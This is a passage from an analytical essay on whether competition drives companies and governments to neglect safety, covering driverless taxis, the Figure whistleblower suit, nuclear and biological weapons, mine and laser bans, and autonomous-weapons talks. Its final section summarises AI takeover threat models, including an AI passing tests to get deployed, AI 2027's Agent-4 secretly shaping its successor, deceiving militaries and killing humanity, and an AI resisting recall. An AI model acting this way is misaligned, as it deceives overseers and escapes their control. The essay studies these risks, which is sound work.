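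Both companies have had to correct faults. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Waymo has issued several recalls since February 2024, including two on a single day in 2026, one of them for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In October NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

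### Did the cautious company lose ground?

Waymo has its own safety problems. On 5 November 2026, three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway. On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV as saying that earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

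Waymo then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second such pause that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Competition from Tesla gave Waymo a reason to open freeway routes quickly, but Waymo would have wanted them even without a rival, because passengers want faster journeys to airports and suburbs. Waymo's managers chose to accept the risk of keeping its cars on freeways after repeated incidents, and they could have chosen differently.

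Waymo was slower than Cruise but has not lost the market, even without freeways. Its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week in mid-November, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Uber and GM no longer develop driverless taxis, and Tesla still operates on a much smaller scale.

This does not prove that caution wins. Waymo started years before the others, and Alphabet could afford to wait for a profit. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a long lead can take precautions and still win, so Waymo's caution may have been a result of its lead rather than the cause. Tesla could also overtake Waymo with cheaper cars. But in American driverless taxis, the careful company has so far beaten its more reckless rivals, which contradicts the claim that careful companies always lose.

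### A safety engineer's complaint against Figure

Robot makers usually test their machines in private, so most of what outsiders learn about their safety comes from the companies themselves or from disputes with former staff. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in federal court in California. According to CNBC's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), he alleged that Figure fired him in September, days after he made his most detailed safety complaints. He said he had warned the company's leaders that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

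Gruendel also alleged that Figure had shown investors a safety plan and then weakened it in the same month their investment closed. Figure replied that it had fired him for poor performance and that his claims were false, and said it would disprove them in court.

If the former employee is right, the case is better evidence of competition for investors than of a race with another robot maker. Investors cared enough about safety to want a plan, but could not easily check whether Figure followed it. If Figure is right, its safety work may have been adequate, and the former employee may have been mistaken or resentful. The complaint alone is not enough to tell which is true, and it is poor evidence about other humanoid companies.

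### Regulators who fear losing an industry

Governments can also compete by offering companies looser rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed the cars and criticised California's regulation. Fifteen months later one of them killed Herzberg, and the NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Arizona's use of light regulation to attract business from a rival state is closer to a race to the bottom than anything investigators documented inside Uber.

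Federal rules did little to prevent this. NHTSA asked developers to submit assessments of their own safety, but this was voluntary, and the agency did not publish evaluations of the assessments. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had given testing permits to 62.

American officials now cite rivalry with China as a reason to keep federal rules light. When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new policy on driverless cars in April 2025, he said the country was in a race with China to innovate. The policy made it easier to exempt the cars from older vehicle standards and reduced what companies had to report about some crashes. Duffy also promised to put safety first, and some of the older standards make little sense for a driverless car, such as those that assume it has a steering wheel.

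The claim that stricter rules would let Chinese companies take over the market is weak for the United States but more plausible for other countries. The Commerce Department already restricts Chinese software in internet-connected cars, so Chinese taxis can't replace American ones on American streets. But Chinese companies already run driverless taxis in the Gulf states, and American competitors could reach such places later if rules at home delayed them.

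China has also been tightening some of its rules. In February 2025 BYD, the country's largest electric-car maker, announced that it would put driver assistance in nearly all its models at no extra charge, which pressed its competitors to do the same. On 29 March a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three students. Xiaomi said driver assistance had been steering the car at 116 kilometres per hour until seconds before it hit a barrier. The software had warned of an obstacle, but the driver took over too late.

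In April the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as "autonomous driving" or test unfinished features on customers. It also tightened its control over software updates, and in September it proposed mandatory safety standards. A carmaker that made these changes alone might have lost sales to BYD, but the ministry applied them to every company at once. The rules show that a government can restrain an industry during both a price war and a contest with the United States. They cover driver assistance rather than driverless taxis, so they are not evidence that China is stricter in general.

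### Why aviation differs from emissions testing

In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt looked for a race to the bottom in aviation and found little sign of one. Aircraft makers compete fiercely, yet they had been slow to use AI in systems where an error could cause a crash. This was partly because regulators must approve such systems first, and it is hard to prove in advance how a machine-learning system will behave. The finding suggests that the industry is cautious, but it doesn't show how aircraft makers would act if AI offered a large advantage and approval were easy.

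*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) concluded that competition had encouraged illegal leniency among American garages that test cars' exhaust emissions. It analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Restrictions on the price of a test made the leniency worse, because a garage that can't compete on price has to attract customers some other way.

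The main difference is what the customer wants. An airline passenger wants a safe aircraft, but a driver who brings a polluting car to an emissions test wants it to pass. Competition rewards companies for pleasing their customers, even when this harms other people.

Accidents also expose unsafe aircraft, because investigators examine every airliner crash, whereas a car that should have failed its emissions test looks the same as one that deserved to pass. Relatives can sue an aircraft maker after a crash, but people with asthma can't hold a lenient garage liable because nobody can trace an attack to the cars it passed.

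A plane crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether, so each airline has a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Driverless-car companies have a similar interest. The New York Times reported that after the crash in San Francisco, Cruise's rivals worried that its problems would bring tougher rules for all of them. By contrast, when a garage passes a car that should fail its emissions test, competing garages lose at most a customer.

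Strong regulators matter because the other protections can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation had visible accidents, heavy liability and frightened passengers, but these protections worked only after people had died. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had been under great pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and that the federal regulator had left too much of the safety approval to Boeing itself. Emissions testing has a similar weakness, because the state relies on garages to enforce its rules against their own customers.

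Driverless taxis in California resemble aviation in most of these respects. Passengers want to arrive safely, crashes are public, and the DMV can withdraw a permit, as it did with Cruise. The owner of a Tesla with driver assistance also wants to be safe, but is usually responsible for supervising the software, so Tesla may avoid part of the cost of a crash. Factory workers beside humanoid robots have weaker protection. The employer chooses the robot, the worker bears much of the danger, and few people outside the building will hear about a near miss.

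## Have rivals held back from a weapon before, and did the limits last?

China's industry ministry could restrain every carmaker in the country at once, but nobody has that power over governments that build weapons, so each government has to predict what its rivals will do. In a few cases, captured papers, defectors and memoirs later showed whether the prediction was right. Governments have also agreed to limit weapons that were in use or nearly ready, and how those agreements fared helps show when an agreement can protect a country as well as the weapon would.

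### The fear of a German bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium could make an atomic bomb. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people from it, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. They advised Britain to start work quickly, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. Their memorandum is an early example of the disadvantage version and states the no-alternative premise outright.

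The fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and research continued only on a small scale. That December, physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. German physicists had still not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended.

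The Germans knew little about the American project, so it hardly influenced their decision. The Allies were right that their conduct would not change Germany's choice, but they predicted that choice incorrectly.

A prediction that turns out to be wrong can still justify a precaution if the danger is great enough. Suppose that a German monopoly on the bomb would have done the Allies 100 units of harm, and that having their own bomb would have reduced the harm to 40. Building an Allied bomb would then have prevented 6 units of harm on average if the chance of a German bomb was one in ten, but only 0.06 if the chance was one in a thousand.

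In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so the original reason for building the American one was gone. Joseph Rotblat left the laboratory at Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up. He was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. The others carried on, partly because the war with Japan continued. Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians.

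The American atomic bomb project helped to create a nuclear rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He took this as a sign of secret work and warned Stalin. Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied an American design that spies had supplied.

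### "Can the Russians do it?"

The Soviet test started an argument in Washington about the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against a rush to build one. All eight members present agreed, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer.

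Six of them answered the claim that Moscow would build the hydrogen bomb anyway. They wrote that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Russians from making their own, and that if the Russians ever used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reply as hydrogen bombs. They were prepared to accept that the Russians would build the weapon whatever America did, but they rejected the idea that America had no alternative to building it too.

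The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to promise not to develop it. They thought the promise could work without inspectors because any country developing the bomb would have to test it, and others could probably detect the test.

America's military chiefs replied that it would be intolerable if only the Soviet Union had the weapon. On 31 January 1950 President Truman discussed the decision with three senior officials for about seven minutes. According to Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They said yes, and Truman replied that he then had no choice. He had asked only whether Moscow could build the weapon, but the independence premise also requires that Moscow would have gone ahead if Washington had held back.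 Washington never tested this by proposing the promise.

Soviet sources later suggested that Moscow would have gone ahead. Its physicists had begun to study fusion weapons by 1946. In 1948 the government set up a second group, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, soon came up with a workable design. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and that nothing could have dissuaded him.

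American work did influence the Soviet programme, however. The Soviet government took the hydrogen bomb seriously partly because the spy Klaus Fuchs had reported American research on it. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision, it ordered its scientists to build a bomb to Sakharov's design. The timing suggests that Truman's announcement sped up an existing programme.

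The committee's advice may have been sound even if the prediction about Moscow was correct. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb and, two weeks later, an ordinary atomic bomb that yielded 500 kilotons. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 yielded less, 400 kilotons, and got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union did not test a full hydrogen bomb until November 1955. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 120.

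Herbert York, the first director of America's second weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could safely have waited for a Soviet test before building its own hydrogen bomb. His claim can't be tested, but the size of the American arsenal supports it. If Sakharov was right about Stalin, the promise that Fermi and Rabi wanted would probably have failed. Proposing it would still have carried little risk, because American scientists could have continued their research while watching for a test.

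### A ban that one side broke

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for any other country. His government had concluded that germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so poorer countries might have learned from American research how to threaten the United States.

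The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons such as anthrax and smallpox. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

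Many of them seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said he was convinced of it until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. The United States may have encouraged the belief. According to Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, double agents had earlier fed Moscow false reports of secret American work on such weapons. Leading Soviet biologists were also motivated by the prospect of money and freedom to pursue modern genetics.

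Outsiders learned about the programme through an accident and from people who left it. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme in detail. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

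Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the Biological Weapons Convention. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American advocacy group, points out that rivals agreed to it at the height of the Cold War. An article in The Conversation by an organiser of an open letter against autonomous weapons overstates the convention's success when it lists biological weapons among those the United Nations has "very successfully banned". One of the convention's main sponsors broke it for about 20 years. The convention shows that rivals can sign a treaty in a tense period, but making sure they obey it is much harder.

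Still, the Soviet breach did the United States no obvious military harm. The independence premise was true, since American restraint did not stop the Soviet programme. But the disadvantage premise was false, because Nixon had given up a weapon that added little to what the country already had.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. These weapons were close to deployment. China had offered one for sale that year, and the United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled that same year. The ban took effect in 1998, and according to an article in The Conversation, nobody was using blinding lasers in Syria or on any other battlefield when the article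 appeared.

The treaty banning blinding lasers has no inspectors, so other factors must explain why the limit lasted. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against the lasers with doctors' accounts of what sudden blindness does to a person, and few officers wanted to defend such a weapon. Armies also lost little by giving it up, because a soldier with a rifle can already stop an enemy soldier, and the ban allows lasers that measure distance, disable cameras or dazzle people temporarily.

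These exceptions made the ban easy to accept but also made it less clear what the ban covered. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen. China denied it. Even if the Pentagon was right, a minor injury does not show that anyone designed the laser to blind.

### Landmines and the states that border Russia

Antipersonnel mines were harder to ban because dozens of armies already used them. In 1997 Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban among countries that wanted one. They did this outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any member can block a decision. More than 160 countries eventually joined the ban. By 2015 members had destroyed 46 million mines, according to The Conversation.

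The United States, Russia and China did not join the Mine Ban Treaty, but it probably influenced some countries that never signed. American forces used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and the worldwide trade in them nearly ended. The stigma against mines was only part of the reason. The United States had banned exports in 1992, before the treaty existed, and its forces mostly fought far from home, so they had little need for minefields to protect a border.

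Russia's neighbours do have a military use for antipersonnel mines. Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, which showed how useful mines still were to a defender. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, even though Ukraine was a member of the treaty banning them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the treaty. Ukraine said it was suspending its membership, although the treaty does not let a country leave in the middle of a war. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay.

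Finland had destroyed about a million anti-personnel mines after joining the mine ban treaty in 2012, and Russia had not followed its example. The Finns were right that Russia would keep its mines whatever they did, but this was already true when they joined. The risk of invasion had since grown, which made it more dangerous to go without the mines. The governments that left the treaty had legal substitutes, including anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by hand, but they no longer thought these were enough.

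Mines are much simpler than AI-controlled drones, but the treaty's definition is also relevant to drones because it already distinguishes between weapons triggered by an operator and weapons triggered by their victims. It defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty therefore bans an explosive charge with a tripwire but allows the same charge if a soldier has to press a button.

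### How the Geneva talks ended

Governments have also held talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) found that they still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is and how to regulate it. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, wanted them to start negotiating an agreement by the end of 2026, and they could do so at a major conference in Geneva that November.

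The prospects for rules on autonomous weapons looked poor by September, when a group of government experts met to finish a draft that could serve as a basis for them. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that most countries at the meeting supported the draft, but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes. According to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, the two countries forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI.

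The United States and Russia also removed requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report on the same investigation from China's state news agency. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Some of the deleted safeguards resembled the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which President Trump had ordered the department to revise in June.

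The November conference began on the 16th. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal.

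Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers such as the European Union, and the other countries continued informally to get around its veto, as Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, recounts. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the text. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the changes in wording are specific:

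| Time | What the draft would have had countries do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, final text | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

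Russia reportedly rejected both the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, diplomats announced that experts would work on the instrument, which could be binding or optional, and report back in 2028. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries in favour of firm rules had given way because they feared leaving with nothing.

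### The reasons on each side

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes a paper of 4 November in which the United States gave its reasons for opposing a ban. American officials argued that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and that governments could adopt optional rules sooner than a treaty and update them as technology changed. They said a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, leaving different armies under different laws. They also argued that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians, so new prohibitions might prevent useful improvements. They proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document.

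Russia has said less about its reasons. Le Poidevin reported in September that Russia, India and Turkey shared the American view that existing law provides a framework, but the Russian mission in Geneva declined to comment. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules in November. They did not list China, which said in 2018 that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that few would qualify. One condition was that nobody could switch the weapon off once it had started.

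Supporters of binding rules say existing law is not enough, partly because it assumes that a person decides to attack. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that commanders must remain accountable and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law". According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*, if a drone kills civilians, blame might fall on the commander who sent it, the soldier who set its mission or the company that wrote its software. Hinds also considers it wrong in principle to let an algorithm decide who dies, however accurate it becomes. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) renewed its call for a binding treaty.

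Better technology could answer only some of these objections. If autonomous drones made fewer mistakes than pilots, the American argument about protecting civilians would be stronger, but Hinds's moral objection would remain. Clear rules could assign responsibility to the commander, but a commander can hardly be responsible for behaviour that nobody could predict. The removal of "predictably" and "reliably" from the September draft is therefore hard to reconcile with the American claim that existing law is enough.

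As Edwards describes it, the American paper gives no reasons that depend on what Russia or China will do. Rivalry was more visible in 2023, when the American position was summarised as a fear that a treaty would hobble the countries that obeyed it (Breaking Defense, 2023). This fear is a form of the disadvantage premise, and the Soviet biological programme shows that it has some basis. But it is a reason to want good inspections, and the American paper instead proposed a voluntary document without the force of a treaty.

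The talks don't show whether either country would hold back if the other did. Each might be in a stag hunt, willing to accept limits if it trusted the other to do the same, or might want the weapons regardless. Russia's refusal even to negotiate makes the second more likely in its case. The United States can fairly cite that refusal as a reason to doubt a treaty, but it can't claim to have tried every alternative, because it opposed binding rules itself.

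Some campaigners now want to leave the CCW and negotiate a treaty among willing countries, as the opponents of landmines did. The Future of Life Institute notes that this would also include the 66 UN members that don't belong to the CCW. A treaty without Russia and the United States could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and embarrassing to use, but it would do little to reassure Finland or Poland, which have just left the landmine treaty.

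### Can outsiders tell whether a person chose the target?

Any limit on autonomy would be harder to check than the earlier ones, because the difference between an allowed weapon and a forbidden one may lie entirely in its software. Past breaches could at least leave physical signs:

| Limited or proposed limit | How outsiders could discover a breach |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen bombs (proposed in 1949) | Detecting a test from abroad |
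| Biological weapons | An outbreak, an accident or a defector |
| Blinding lasers | Soldiers with permanent eye injuries |
| Antipersonnel mines | Mines in the ground and the people they injure |
| Autonomous weapons | Software, records or a witness from inside the programme |

A drone does the same damage whether a pilot or an algorithm picked the target. If it keeps flying after jamming cuts its radio link, it may only be finishing an attack that its pilot began. The same weapon can also work with or without a person choosing its targets. The Conversation describes a South Korean sentry gun with an automatic mode that can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away. A visitor who saw the gun with its operator could not tell whether soldiers would use that mode in a war.

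Engineers can learn more from wreckage, as Ukrainians did when they recovered Russian drones. The processor, cameras and stored software may show that a drone could search for targets without a pilot. But engineers get this evidence only after an attack, and it shows what the drone could do rather than what it did in that attack. In peacetime there is no wreckage, and few armies would let a rival's inspectors read their weapons' code, since the inspectors might also learn how to defeat the weapons.

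Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a way around this problem in 2013. For each attack, an army would record what the operator saw and the order the operator gave. It would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code calculated from it. If investigators later questioned the attack, the army would hand over the record, and they could check it against the code, because any change to the record would produce a different code.

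The method would let an honest army prove that a person had ordered a particular strike. It would not show whether that person had looked carefully, and an army could leave an illegal attack unregistered. It also could not rule out a hidden automatic mode that an army planned to switch on when war began. The Soviet Union needed years and a network of institutes to break the biological weapons treaty, but an army that had 10,000 piloted drones with suitable computers might need only a software update to break a limit on autonomy.

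Imperfect monitoring could still help. In the earlier stag hunt, a government held back only if it was at least 67% sure that its rival would. If it had an even chance of catching a cheating rival in time to match it, it would need to be only 50% sure, and with a 90% chance, only about 17% sure. Timing matters most for software, because an army that discovers cheating on the first day of a war is too late to match it.

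Limits on how armies use autonomous weapons might be easier to check than limits on software. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, according to Edwards. Investigators can often see whether a drone attacked a person or a tank, though they would still have to prove that it acted alone. But an army that used autonomy only against missiles, drones and vehicles would have less reason to equip its weapons with software for recognising people.

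Such a rule would also restrict armies less than a complete ban, just as the laser treaty let them keep most of their lasers. They could keep automatic defences against missiles and drones. The rule would be hardest to maintain where jamming is heavy and infantry are the main target, as on much of the front in Ukraine. An army that obeyed it there would lose some attacks when its drones lost contact with their pilots, so it would have a stronger reason to cheat than any army had with blinding lasers.

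## Could rivalry lead people to give AI control of robots before they trust it?

For writers on AI risk, the worst outcome would be an AI system with harmful aims that already ran factories, vehicles or weapons. No government or company would want that, but these writers usually argue that competition could lead them to allow it. For example, armies that cannot check each other's software may each hand more decisions to their own software in case their rivals have done the same. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list competitive pressure among the "risk amplifiers", which make every other danger from AI more likely and more severe.

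### What a harmful AI could do with machines

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as engineering or military strategy. He argues that because money, computers and machines help with almost any aim, a system whose aims differed from its makers' would have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from taking them back. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

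Carlsmith thinks an AI system seeking power could take over a factory, laboratory or weapon much more easily if it were automated than if it depended on human labour. General-purpose robots would be especially useful to the system because it could use them to build other things. In 2021 he put the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, and he calls such estimates subjective and unstable.

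### Why someone might deploy it anyway

Carlsmith writes that if engineers could not stop a cleaning robot from killing cats, we should expect few cleaning robots rather than many dead cats. He worries more about a system that passes its tests and does valuable work, but would seek power in circumstances the testers did not foresee. A sufficiently capable system might even behave well in tests in order to be deployed.

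He compares such systems to chimpanzees bred to be smarter than people. The chimps stay in a laboratory and design vaccines and military strategies in return for food, though they would seize power if they got the chance. In a pandemic, somebody would want to use them. People who refused their help would lose elections, customers and wars to people who accepted it.

Competition strengthens the temptation to give AI control of robots before trusting it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a close rival is more likely to fall behind by being cautious. Each developer also suffers only part of the harm from a disaster, as a polluter suffers only part of the harm from climate change. If many developers can build such systems, one overconfident developer may be enough to cause harm.

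Carlsmith doesn't think competition has to lead people to give AI control of robots before they trust it. Drug companies also gain by being first, yet regulation, lawsuits and customers can keep them from racing to the bottom on safety. He thinks the effect of competition on AI is an empirical question that abstract models can't settle.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, are more pessimistic. They think a failure to stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover. Like Scharre, they fear that armies will compete on speed. In their scenario, military leaders would prefer every country to automate less, but they automate anyway because they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. One side's system then mistakes a malfunction for an attack and retaliates, the other side's systems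 respond, and the war ends before anyone understands how it started.

Hendrycks and colleagues also give an example with invented numbers. Military leaders believe that making their weapons more autonomous brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think rational leaders may accept the 10% risk.

This is an extreme form of the balance-of-risk premise. If the leaders are sure to win as long as they keep control, deploying reduces their expected loss only if losing control is less than 9.9 times as bad as losing the war (0.99 ÷ 0.1). If the rival deploys too and the war becomes an even contest, the limit falls to 5.4 times. For the world as a whole, human extinction is surely more than 5.4 times as bad as one side's defeat, but a ruler who expects to be killed after a defeat may not see much difference.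 If both sides deploy and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%.

In business, the handover would be more gradual. Companies that replace workers with cheaper and faster AI can undercut the rest, which then have to follow. Business soon moves too quickly for people to keep up, so managers let AI make more of the decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to develop in only 25 months while it was losing customers to imports. The fuel tank could explode in a rear collision, and people died. The Pinto supports the claim that competition can lead a company to neglect safety. The comparison is limited, though, because the AI system Carlsmith describes would try to prevent a recall like the one Ford was able to carry out.

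### The race in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, illustrates this reasoning. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it. With a Chinese competitor only two months behind, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

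Agent-5 could attempt a coup immediately but decides against it, because people could still switch it off and have the advantage in physical force. It waits for them to give it machines. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. The generals set aside their discomfort about removing people from decisions.

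Both countries then create special economic zones where AI plans production and few regulations apply. People build the factories by following detailed instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month, about 240 times the rate at which companies shipped humanoids in the first half of 2026. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

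The scenario has another ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a more transparent system. China is equally close behind in both endings, so in this story rivalry makes the disaster more likely but not inevitable.

The independence premise also looks false in the version that ends in disaster. China falls three months behind, and its leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The United States carries on because it expects to win, even though its rival has offered to stop. Later, the warnings about Chinese weapons come from the AI that is seeking deployment. A real government in that position would need a way to learn about its rival without relying on its own AI.

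### How fast robots could build more robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) calculates how quickly an automated economy could grow. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, can operate robots, and can compete with human workers on cost. He thinks current systems are not close to this.

Binder uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today a country gains little by building extra factories if it has no workers to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If factories could build robots to do the work, a country could put most of its output into more factories and robots. Binder finds that physical output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested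 only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

His estimate assumes the production methods of 2017 and no new inventions. The price of robots does not affect it much, since robots and their chips make up a small part of total output. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, but no humanoid on sale can yet replace a worker so completely.

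Growth would start more slowly because few automated factories exist. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double after AGI arrives, and electricity generation takes about four years. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, have discussed the case for faster growth, with doubling times of a week. In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill describe a progression from AI that directs human workers, to robots that build robots, to machines that assemble products atom by atom. Nobody can yet do atom-by-atom manufacturing on an industrial scale.

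If these estimates are right, they greatly strengthen the disadvantage premise. A country that starts two years before its rival would produce four times as much if output doubled every year, but only about 5% more if output doubled every 30 years. Binder concludes that if the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post AGI growth*, covers why competition would make it hard for countries to choose slower growth.

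A short delay would be much less of a disadvantage. Even if output doubled every year, a country that waited two months to test its AI would let its rival produce only about 12% more. So although Binder's figures are a strong argument against giving up automation permanently, they give little support for handing factories to an AI that has just shown signs of deceiving its makers.

### Would factories and institutions slow the handover?

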